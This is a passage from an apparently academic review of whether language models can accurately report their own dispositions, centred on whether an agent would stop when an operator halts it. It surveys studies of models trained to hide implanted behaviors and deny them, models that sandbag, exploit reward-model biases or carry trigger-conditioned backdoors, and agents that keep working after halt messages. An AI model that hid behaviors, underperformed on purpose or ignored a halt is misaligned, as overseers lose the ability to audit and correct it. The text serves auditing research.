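Singh and colleagues object that nothing in this process requires the model to represent its own tendency. They accept that self-simulation can give a model information that an outsider could not recover from the prompt, but argue that the model only extracts a property from an ordinary computation. To work out that "u" is the second letter of "Fuji", the model needs the word but does not need to register that it would have said it. They compare this to sentiment analysis, where a model also reads something off its internal states and nobody calls the result introspection.

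A single simulation also covers only one of the thousands of possible tasks to which a claim like "I stop when an operator tells me to" applies. Similarly, tapping a glass once and hearing it crack reveals something about the glass, but not how hard a blow it could take or whether it breaks more easily when cold. To give a reliable general answer, the agent would have to simulate many different interruptions and combine the results, which is a lot to fit into a single pass. It could do this in writing, but it would have to invent the cases itself.

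The defender can reply that the same is true of any test of a disposition, including a staged one. That seems right, but a staged test at least exercises the disposition itself. A simulation exercises the tendency to respond to a description of a halt, and different weights could produce the response to a real one. The difference hardly matters for Binder and colleagues' short prompts, because the description contains the entire situation. In those cases it is reasonable to call a correct simulation access to the disposition, at least in the sense that the report depends on the weights that produce the behavior.

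For halting, the agent has that kind of access only to the extent that the description and the real message engage the same weights.

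## Answering from learned descriptions of oneself

An agent asked whether it would halt when interrupted can answer by recalling what it has learned about AI systems like itself, without simulating an interruption. A stored statement such as "I stop when an operator tells me to" is a learned self-description.

Such statements can come from several stages of training. A model's initial training text includes news reports, research papers and stories about AI assistants, and conversations with earlier chatbots. Developers may add documents that describe the character they want the model to have, including its attitude to being stopped. Later, people or other models compare its replies, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. If raters prefer "Of course I would stop" to "I'm not sure", the model learns to say the first, and the raters usually cannot check whether it is true. Phil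 Blandfort and Urja Pawar point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that neither initial training nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

The weights that store the description can differ from those that produce the behavior, so the answer is right only if training made the description and the behavior agree. This may happen often, because a developer who wants an agent to stop will probably reward it both for stopping and for saying that it would. The description and the behavior could also agree because the model works out what "the assistant" does and what "the assistant" says from one stored picture of that character, so that training that changes the picture changes both.

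### How description and behavior come apart

Suppose a company fine-tunes an agent on thousands of records of completed tasks. No record contains an interruption, so the agent learns to carry on to the end. The records don't mention halting either, so its stored description of how it responds to shutdown doesn't change. The description can also change while the behavior stays the same, if a developer trains the agent only to give better answers about shutdown. A description learned from text about older assistants may never have fitted this agent.

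Fine-tuning often has unintended side effects, so it can be used to test whether a model's description of itself stays accurate when its behavior changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned for purposes not necessarily related to safety and published on the website Hugging Face. They compared each model with its original version on 1,523 safety test prompts, then asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as cyberattacks. Models with no training for this task were right 12.9 to 31.8 percent of the time, depending on the model family and test set, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing.

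A developer who relied on these answers would have done worse than by guessing. But scores that far below chance don't measure only ignorance, since they suggest that the models favored a wrong answer or gave replies that fit none of the three labels. The question also asks the fine-tuned model to compare itself with an original model it has never observed.

Questionnaires give similar results for models as released by their developers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered them 30 times, and 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behavior. The models' answers were consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial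 exception, at 0.40. For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models and 0.18 with ratings by people, which could mean that language models share an idea of responsiveness that people don't.

### Comparing predictions with measured behavior

A low correlation alone doesn't show where a self-description comes from, so Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions that required no self-knowledge. They tested six small or mid-size models and three that they class as frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the frontier models both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

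Five of the nine evaluations used short exchanges. They tested how accurately the model answered exam questions and whether it gave up a right answer when a user disagreed, chose an answer it believed wrong because that answer earned more points, showed demographic bias, or lied under pressure. The other four had the model act as an agent and tested whether it used a forbidden tool under growing pressure, broke an airline's policy for a customer, handed the customer over to a human, or did something like blackmail when its goals were threatened.

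Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving up right answers, each condition is an exam subject. The experimenters measured how often the model backed down in each subject, then asked it to predict how often it would do so "out of 100 situations like this." The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicts 0 percent for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to back down.

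Because the measured rates contain chance error, even perfect predictions would not correlate perfectly with them. For example, if the true rate is 30 percent, a rate measured on 20 questions in a subject has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To estimate the best possible score, or noise ceiling, the experimenters simulated pairs of repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. If the repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation where the repeats correlated below 0.5 or the behavior never varied, which left 93 of 108.

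| Who answers, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The models' answers about themselves were nearly useless when they had only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −0.10 to +0.03, so asking about the model itself probably gave very little advantage, if any. A record of past behavior helped a separate model at least as much as it helped the models themselves. Models that saw their own measured rates on other conditions scored +0.19, while a separate model reading the same records scored +0.28.

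The +0.35 for other models comes from averaging several answers, which removes some of their random error, so it does not show that any one of those models knew more than the model in question. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's predictions against its own behavior, where the correlation was +0.27, and against that of each other model, where it was +0.25.

That comparison also addresses an objection to the generic question. A model asked about "capable AI agents" might simulate its own response and report that, in which case the generic question would do as well as the question about the model itself, even if the model had access to its dispositions. Preliminary data gave some evidence of this. When models saw exam questions and predicted the accuracy of a different, named model, their predictions fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's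 (+0.21). But if such simulation had supplied much information specific to the model, its predictions should have fitted its own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, and on the final test they fitted it barely better.

Models that share a general picture of AI assistants would give similar answers if asked whether an agent would stop when told to, and those answers would be about equally accurate for all of the models.

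### How much there was to know

A model can show self-knowledge only where its behavior differs from that of other models. If every model does worse on law questions than on geography questions, any model could predict this and be right about all of them.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was specific to a model by comparing its rates with the average rates of the others. If r is the correlation between the two and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share is

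1 − (r/c)²

For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 0.56. This table gives the estimated share for six of the evaluations and the correlations for predictions based on the exact items.

| Behavior | Model-specific share | About itself | About AI agents | Others about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
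| Using a forbidden tool | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

The result for exam questions provides almost no evidence about self-knowledge. Only 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so even a model with perfect access to its own abilities could hardly have beaten a good general prediction.

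Breaking airline policy is at the other extreme, because general knowledge should help little in predicting it. The average behavior of other models had a correlation of −0.09 with a model's own. Self-knowledge could therefore have improved the predictions a lot, and the score of +0.11 seems to be strong evidence against it. However, the models saw only the opening state of each agentic task, while the behavior came at the end of a long conversation with a persistent customer. They may have failed because they could not foresee the conversation. Each model was also tested in only seven conditions, and with so few, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.4. Averaging over eleven models reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

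The most useful negative result concerns demographic bias. Asking a model about itself did no better than asking it about AI agents, even though much of the variation was model-specific, the models saw everything that defined a condition, and there were 33 conditions. The models' answers did contain information that the average behavior of other models lacked, with a correlation of +0.15 after controlling for that average, but this could reflect a better reading of the items rather than self-knowledge.

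The shares are upper bounds on what a model could report, since a stable quirk might leave no information that the model could use in a report. They also depend on which models are compared, because adding a near-twin of one model would make more of its behavior look shared.

The question about halting is closest to the agentic tests, where there is the most to find but the study is least able to find it. Munirathinam's agents responded to halt notices in very different ways, so a general belief about AI agents could not have accurately described all of them.

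### Flattering answers

Asking models about themselves did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than the comparisons they had planned.

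A lower prediction can be more accurate. When the models predicted how often wrong answers would be chosen to earn points, their predictions were on average 2 points too low about themselves and 31 points too high about AI agents. Over all nine evaluations, though, answers based on a description were 19 points too low about the model itself and 7 points too low about AI agents.

The wording of a question seems to affect the kind of answer models give. Models often state a policy when asked about themselves, such as "I would not", and give 0 percent, while the same models more often estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents. In one comparison on preliminary data, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about AI agents. A stored sentence about how an assistant ought to behave would produce such zeros.

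The models might also have accurate information about their behavior but not report it. To test this, the experimenters gave models a list of behaviors and asked only how many they would engage in, so a model could answer without admitting to any particular one. They then estimated the rate of a sensitive behavior by comparing answers for lists with and without it. In the four evaluations where they tried this, the estimates had no correlation with actual behavior. Asking a model which of two situations would be more likely to make it misbehave worked somewhat better, with a correlation of +0.22. For example, a developer could ask the agent whether it would be more likely to ignore a halt message at the beginning of a task or near the end, which it could answer without admitting that it would ignore one at all.

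### Larger models

Larger models did not clearly give better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models' (confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), which is compatible with either no improvement or a modest one. Across all twelve entries, models with better exam scores tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48), but a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. Where reasoning improved predictions from the exact items, it also improved the answers about AI agents.

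Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording and settings of their questions using only the six smaller models. This avoided favoring the frontier models, but the questions may have suited those models poorly. On the smaller models, picking the best settings for each case in hindsight would have raised the self-report correlation by 0.07 on average. Better settings alone are therefore unlikely to reveal extensive self-knowledge, but they could matter in a comparison this close.

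### Training a model on its own record

A developer could try to correct the stored description by training the model on its measured behavior. But this training changes the weights, which may also change the behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behavior, where "yes" endorses the behavior in some questions and "no" endorses it in others. They measured how much more often each model endorsed a behavior when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap varies greatly between models. Each fine-tuning example showed several questions of one kind and how often the model had answered "yes" to them. They then tested predictions of the gap on 40 categories left out of training, and measured the fine-tuned models' behavior again.

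| Model | Correlation with own behavior before training | After training, with old behavior | After training, with new behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.74 | +0.93 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.95 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.85 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.71 | +0.72 | 4 points |

All four models got better at predicting their own behavior, and that behavior changed in all four. Llama's predictions correlated considerably better with its new behavior than with its old behavior, and only Qwen's predictions fitted the old behavior better. The correlations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the fine-tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be. But a correlation would miss a shift that was the same in every category, so the overall level of Llama's predictions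 could still have been out of date.

The improvement was also narrow. The models' self-reports about their exam accuracy and about giving up right answers did not consistently improve. Llama's self-reports about demographic bias became more accurate by 0.22, but the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13. Fine-tuning had made Llama more typical, so a general description fitted it better.

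Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, in which a model predicts a property of its response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its self-reports about general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesize that training can draw on the response to one prompt because it is present in the activations, whereas a rate across many situations is not present in any single forward pass. If so, training on rates could only store another description, linking a type of question to a number. An agent trained on a record of its past interruptions might likewise learn how often it stopped, but the developer would have to interrupt it again to find out whether it still stopped that often.

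### Telling recall from access

To find out whether the agent is recalling a description, an experimenter can change its behavior without changing the description and see which of the two its report follows. Checking the opposite combination as well helps to separate recall from a general belief about AI assistants. Suppose one copy of the agent carries on after a halt message but has learned the sentence "I stop when told", and another copy stops but has learned "I carry on". The answers to "Would you stop?" would then depend on their source:

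| Source of the answer | Carries on, has learned "I stop" | Stops, has learned "I carry on" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored self-description | Yes | No |
| General picture of AI assistants | Yes | Yes |
| The disposition itself | No | Yes |

Answers that match the last row would rule out recall of the trained sentence but not causal bypassing, because training could have changed the behavior and the answer by separate paths.

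Existing experiments have carried out parts of this test, with mixed results. When Binder and colleagues altered models' behavior, the models' predictions of that behavior mostly changed to match. Models trained to have new preferences could also report how much weight they gave those preferences. But when Fu and colleagues taught models new facts, the models' judgments of what they knew often did not change accordingly.

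In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients without mentioning any rule in the training data. He had the model write 900 recipes, replaced the five ingredients, including garlic and butter, with fixed substitutes, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. When asked which ingredients it would use for new dishes, the model left out all five about 90 percent of the time, up from 4 percent before fine-tuning. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five.

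The untrained model had named 0.48, but this was hardly self-knowledge, since it almost never avoided all five. The fine-tuned model's failure may also have another explanation. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five ingredients for only 36 percent of dishes, compared with 93 percent before training. Training had apparently made it less likely to write "butter" in any context, so it could not easily name butter as something it avoided. A question with numbered options would let it answer without writing the word.

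Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the constraint, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted what went into its recipes 87.8 percent of the time. Guessing from how often each ingredient appeared would have been right 77.4 percent of the time. But in the recipes behind these figures, the model left out garlic only 19 percent of the time, too rarely for a model that leaves out all five ingredients in nine dishes out of ten, so it is unclear whether the 87.8 percent applies to the fine-tuned model. Even if it does, listing ingredients for a dish is much the same task as writing the recipe, so a model could do it by following its tendency to leave ingredients out, without being able to describe that tendency.

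In a further run, Agarwal added 20 examples in which the model stated which ingredients it avoids. When asked for a list, it still named only 0.16 of the five on average. When told in the question that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, it named at least one 43 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without the extra examples. It left out all five in 78 percent of dishes, down from 90 percent. This was a single run on one small model, but it suggests that teaching a description can disturb the behavior it describes. An experimenter who teaches an agent the sentence "I stop when told" would therefore need to repeat the interruption tests afterwards.

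## Training models to report their learned behavior

A model that has learned the sentence "I stop when told" can repeat it whether or not it is true. To rule out repetition, a developer could train a model on correct reports about some of its dispositions and then ask it about others. If the model answers the new questions correctly, it can't be repeating reports from its training.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report the preferences of invented characters, which the models had learned from examples. Each character made one kind of decision; Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The models had seen 50 choices per character but not the numbers, from −100 to +100, that set how much each attribute of an option counted.

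The models might not have learned exactly these values, so the experimenters had them make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the values the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended values at 0.84 and 0.87. The experimenters then presented further decisions and asked the models only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, not what they would choose.

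Next, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. In a final experiment, they trained the models on correct reports for all 100 characters and tested them on 100 new ones, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. This table shows how closely the reports correlated with the values in use:

| Preferences | GPT-4o, before report training | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
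|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. Training on correct reports improved the models' reports about preferences that the examples never mentioned, including those from their original training.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to use the scale. For example, a model that had rarely given an attribute a negative number could do better after seeing many of them, without knowing any more about its preferences. Common sense could also help with the new characters. A different model might guess what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal about as accurately as the trained model reports it, so this result should be compared with a different model's guesses.

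Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. As a side effect, fine-tuning on the choices may have made the models tend to report the right values without introspecting. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring while the model answers.

The prompts also favored accurate self-reports, because they put the model in the middle of the kind of decision its preferences affect. The equivalent for the agent would be to show it a half-finished task with a halt message and ask what it is inclined to do.

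### One adapter for many models

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on reports about its own preferences, so they had to know some of those preferences first. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single adapter on thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, then attached it to copies that were not used in training.

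They made 4,760 copies, each with its own hidden topic. One copy, for example, brought up the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a code that started with three particular digits. They attached the new adapter to 4,660 of the copies and trained it to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. The question did not include the code. They then tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, and a language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

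The adapter therefore got the copies to report a trigger-conditioned behavior when the trigger was absent. This is consistent with the two-network argument because attaching an adapter changes the activations. In the earlier example, networks A and B have identical activations on the question because t stays at 0. If an adapter raised t to 2, the unit would switch on in both networks, adding +5 in network A and −5 in network B. Later layers could turn that difference into different answers. The same adapter could thus get the two networks to report their opposite dispositions without containing any information about either.

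Goel and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that the model only has to set off a variant of the behavior. It may also be that the behavior was never fully hidden. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, the score from 20 ordinary questions without it rose to 2.31, so the answers evidently contained some clues. The adapter scored 4.58 on these copies, although it had been trained only on codes.

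When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the three digits instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right with any of the five base models they tried. They compare the problem to a short program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program sometimes prints "yes", but working out which input makes it do so is very hard.

The adapter for hidden topics also transferred poorly to copies that had learned a news story, scoring 1.25, close to the bottom of the scale. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter mainly interprets weights or activations. But its matrices multiply activations, as any other weights do, so it can respond to a copy's weights only through their effect on the activations.

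### How introspection adapters work

Shenoy and colleagues used the same approach with larger models and much more varied behaviors. They call the result an introspection adapter. Most of their experiments start from Llama-3.3-70B, which they call M, and the full training set has 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of M to show a known behavior. The fine-tuning produces a LoRA adapter, Δᵢ, so the copy is M + Δᵢ.
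2. Write first-person descriptions of the behavior, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Attach a second adapter, A, and ask the copy a general question about its behavior. Adjust A to make the correct description more probable, and leave M and Δᵢ unchanged.
4. Repeat this with the other copies, always using the same A.

Training minimizes the usual loss for language models, averaged over copies i, questions x and correct descriptions y:

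L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

For example, if the probability of a correct description rises from 1 to 50 percent, its contribution to the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

The correct answer differs between copies, so the adapter can't succeed by storing one good answer. Some questions hint at the correct answer by naming a type of task, but otherwise only the effects of Δᵢ can indicate which description is right. Shenoy and colleagues removed easier clues from the fine-tuning data. For example, when a copy was supposed to follow a simple rule, such as buying the cheapest home, they rewrote any answers that stated the rule.

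An adapter trained this way often describes behaviors that the copy doesn't have. To reduce these errors, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage that uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They held back a tenth of the behaviors from the first stage, had the adapter describe them, and asked a language model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then paired descriptions so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Other pairs used the true description as the better answer and a description of an unrelated behavior as the worse one.

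Larger models benefited more from the adapters. With the first stage alone, Qwen3 models using an adapter correctly described new behaviors from the training categories 37.7 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10 percent at every size.

### Models that hide their behavior

The main test used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behavior. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some flatter every user, for example, and others give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but behave normally with everyone else. After implanting the behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess to them.

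Another language model then investigates each of these models and makes ten guesses about its behavior. The investigation succeeds if at least one guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report an average success rate of 59 percent when the investigator can use the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best method, and 44 percent with the best method that examines or changes a model's activations.

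The lead over other methods may be smaller than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues report a 58.0 percent success rate for scaffolded text completion, in which an auxiliary model writes the beginnings of many texts and the model under investigation continues them without being asked to describe itself. An investigator who could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

The success rate also measures more than the accuracy of self-reports. The investigator can check the adapter's guesses by testing the model, and can still succeed if nine are wrong and the tenth is right. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter described the behavior correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This shows that it covers a wide range of behaviors, but is only weak evidence of how reliable any single answer is.

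Some of the reports may have been recalled from descriptions in the training data. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. Before the training against confession, all of the models trained on documents often confessed when questioned, but most of those trained on demonstrations did not do so reliably, and the difference persisted after that training. An agent trained on many reports of its own refusal to halt would probably confess to it more readily than one trained only on demonstrations of refusing.

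Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. It had 52 such behaviors, all serving the hidden aim of a higher score. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behavior nobody had trained directly. But the model never said it was trying to raise its score. Similarly, an agent might report that after a halt message it finishes its current command and writes a summary, without reporting a general tendency to keep working.

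### How much the adapter adds

Shenoy and colleagues tested how little training is enough by replacing the adapter on Qwen3-14B with a single vector added to the residual stream at layer 20. The vector raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance.

The vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the particular behavior that each copy reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already accessible in the model's representations and needs only light elicitation. But if the rate without an adapter is below 10 percent, as it was in their comparison of model sizes, a 2.38-fold increase still leaves it below 24 percent.

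A vector could also make the information available by activating weights that would otherwise have no effect, like the unit in networks A and B, so its success doesn't prove that the activations already contained the information. A model that had learned to attach a safety warning to every sentence provides stronger evidence. Even without an adapter, the logit lens showed words related to warnings in the model's middle layers, but they faded before the final layers. With a rank-1 adapter, they sometimes persisted to the end and appeared in the answer. This is a single example, though, and the tendency had no trigger and resembles the constant vectors that narrow fine-tuning can leave in the activations.

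The adapter is worse at reporting behaviors that the base model already had when the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors. In one condition, they added the behavior to a model after training the adapter. In the other, the behavior was in the base model, so every copy used to train the adapter had it, though they never trained the adapter to report it. The two behaviors appeared in 22 and 26 percent of reports in the first condition, but only 8 and 10 percent in the second. Without an adapter, neither model had ever reported its behavior.

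Rates of 8 and 10 percent are still evidence that the adapter can find more than recent changes. But an agent's readiness to halt will usually come from the training that produced the base model, so a developer would face the harder condition.

Shenoy and colleagues list a high rate of false reports as a limitation. When they attached the adapter to the base model, many of the behaviors it reported were ones from the training set that the model did not have. The mix of training behaviors also affects what the adapter tends to report. Adding copies with harmless roles to the mix reduced correct reports about some harmful AuditBench behaviors from an average of 40.5 percent to 25.6 percent, probably because it biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

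A test on two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, shows how false reports limit the method. With the adapter attached, 33.0 percent of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single claim of sandbagging would raise the probability that a model sandbags from 10 percent to only about 19 percent. The details the two models gave were also mostly wrong. They typically claimed to answer a certain kind of question badly unless the user gave a password, which is how the sandbagging models in the training set behaved.

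Models may answer narrower questions more reliably. Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a copy had a particular behavior, and it answered over 90 percent of such questions correctly. A question about halting is also a yes-or-no question about a particular behavior.

Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires privileged access to facts that the model could not have derived from its training data. They leave testing for this to future work. In the abstract of their conference version, they are less cautious and write that the adapter induces "faithful introspection".

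### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

In all of these experiments, researchers chose a behavior, trained a model to have it and then asked the model about it. But developers often need to know about changes that nobody intended. For example, fine-tuning an agent to complete customer orders might make it less likely to stop.

Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report such side effects. They used the published models that had done badly when asked directly whether they had become safer or riskier. They trained on nine of their 13 safety categories and reserved about a tenth of the models for the final test. They also designed a delta-aware adapter, which receives the output of the original weights and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs at each layer it modifies. This gives it a comparison that a deployed model lacks.

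This table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that were not in the training set. The possible answers were "safer", "riskier" and "largely unchanged".

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer in training | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
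| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The standard adapter did better than always guessing the most common answer in only one of the four columns. The delta-aware adapter did better in all four, but by less than a percentage point in the last. On that final test, it also scored below random guessing (26.3 against 31.3) on a measure that weights the three answers equally, which means much of its accuracy there came from favoring a common answer. The final test included about 20 models, so small differences in its results are weak evidence.

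Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the probe remains competitive, so these scores don't show that self-reports have a practical advantage. An adapter can also describe what changed, which a probe can't do. Both kinds of adapter improved these descriptions in every test, and the delta-aware adapter improved them more.

To see what the reports depend on, the researchers gave the same question to both models in ten pairs, where one model had become safer and the other riskier. They then replaced activations in one model with those from the other just before it chose between "safer" and "riskier". The largest effects came from the outputs of the original MLP weights in late layers. Those weights are identical in both models, so their outputs can differ only if their inputs differ. The reports therefore depend on differences that arose earlier in the network. But because the largest effects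 were so close to the answer, the experiment doesn't show where the model first detects that it has changed.

### Behaviors with and without a trigger

Adapters seem more likely to detect a tendency that is always active than one that needs a trigger, but there is little direct evidence for this. Unconditional tendencies are also easier to find without an adapter. A model that flatters everyone will flatter the person questioning it, and the investigators in AuditBench reliably found such behaviors through ordinary conversation.

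*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an introspection adapter on seven fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B whose behaviors appear only under certain conditions. One switches to French when the prompt contains a rare string, and another adds a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. The share of the adapter's answers that reported the hidden behavior ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model. Where it failed, more than 95 percent of its answers described behaviors the model did not have. An adapter can therefore accurately report a behavior that has a trigger, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will work on a particular model. The adapter might have done better on a larger model, since adapters improve with model size.

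Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model. They run the model on prompts from its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and average the difference in its activations. They then train the adapter to answer general questions about the model while keeping its activations close to that difference. The training also encourages the model to describe the behavior instead of acting it out, for example by saying that it switches to French without doing so.

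This method detected all seven behaviors and produced about half as many false reports. Replacing the real difference with a random direction produced no correct reports. However, the fine-tuning prompts include the trigger, so the method gives the model information that the question leaves out, somewhat like concept injection. A developer could use the method to ask about halting only if the agent's fine-tuning data contained interruptions.

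A model may also report a behavior without reporting its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. With the adapter attached, seven of them said that they complied with harmful requests, and said so often enough that a summarizing program identified the behavior at least once in five runs. None of the reports mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues say this is because the ciphers were named only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to write.

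Their grading rules do not require a report to mention the trigger either. A report counts as correct if it describes the same kind of behavior, even if the details differ. In one of the grader's examples, a model that gives overly long answers reports "issues with response length", which counts as correct even though it doesn't specify whether the answers are too long or too short. By that standard, an agent that reported reacting unusually to interruptions would pass without specifying whether it stopped.

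A fair comparison would implant the same behavior in two sets of models, with a trigger in only one set, and use the same adapter on both. Shenoy and colleagues come close to this, because their models with triggers share many behaviors with their models without triggers. The grader would need to score the behavior and the trigger condition separately.

The question about halting is easier than the task at which Goel and colleagues' adapter failed, because it includes the trigger, so the agent doesn't have to search for the input that would make it stop. But nearly every agent stops in some situations and carries on in others, so detecting either tendency would not be enough. An adapter would have to identify which one the halt message triggers, which is more than most of these tests required.

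## What would count as direct access to a disposition

Suppose an introspection adapter got the agent to report, correctly, that a halt message would make it stop. A developer could use that report, but the agent might have produced a true statement about its disposition without inspecting it. Whether it had inspected the disposition depends on what inspecting one would involve. Philosophers raised this problem about people long before language models existed.

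### What a present state can reveal

Alvin Goldman's *The Psychology of Folk Psychology* (1993) raises one version of the problem against the view that people identify their mental states by functional role, meaning what usually causes a state and what it tends to cause. On this view, thirst is roughly the state that makes someone drink if they believe there is water nearby. Goldman asked how anyone could recognize a state by its role from the inside. A person who wakes up with a headache recognizes it immediately, although they may not know its cause and it may not have had any effects yet. Much of a state's role also consists of what it would cause in combination with beliefs and desires that the person may not currently have, and examining the state as it is now does not seem to reveal that.

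Goldman suggested that people recognize at least some of their states by a quality the states have at the time, such as how they feel. This could explain how people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behavior, the example *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses to explain privileged access. Hunger can be felt when the question comes up, but the agent's readiness to stop may have no counterpart in its activations until a halt message arrives.

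Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, presents a similar difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: all desires are dispositional states, people have privileged access to some of their desires, and nobody has privileged access to a dispositional state. He defines privileged access strictly, requiring very secure knowledge that a person gains by a method nobody else could use, even in principle.

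To support the last claim, Peterson cites an argument by the philosopher Brie Gertler. Knowing that one has a disposition means knowing how one would act under certain conditions. Many things would shape people's behavior in a situation they have never faced, and introspection may not reveal all of them. People may have to infer what they would do from their past behavior, and anyone else who knew about that behavior could make the same inference.

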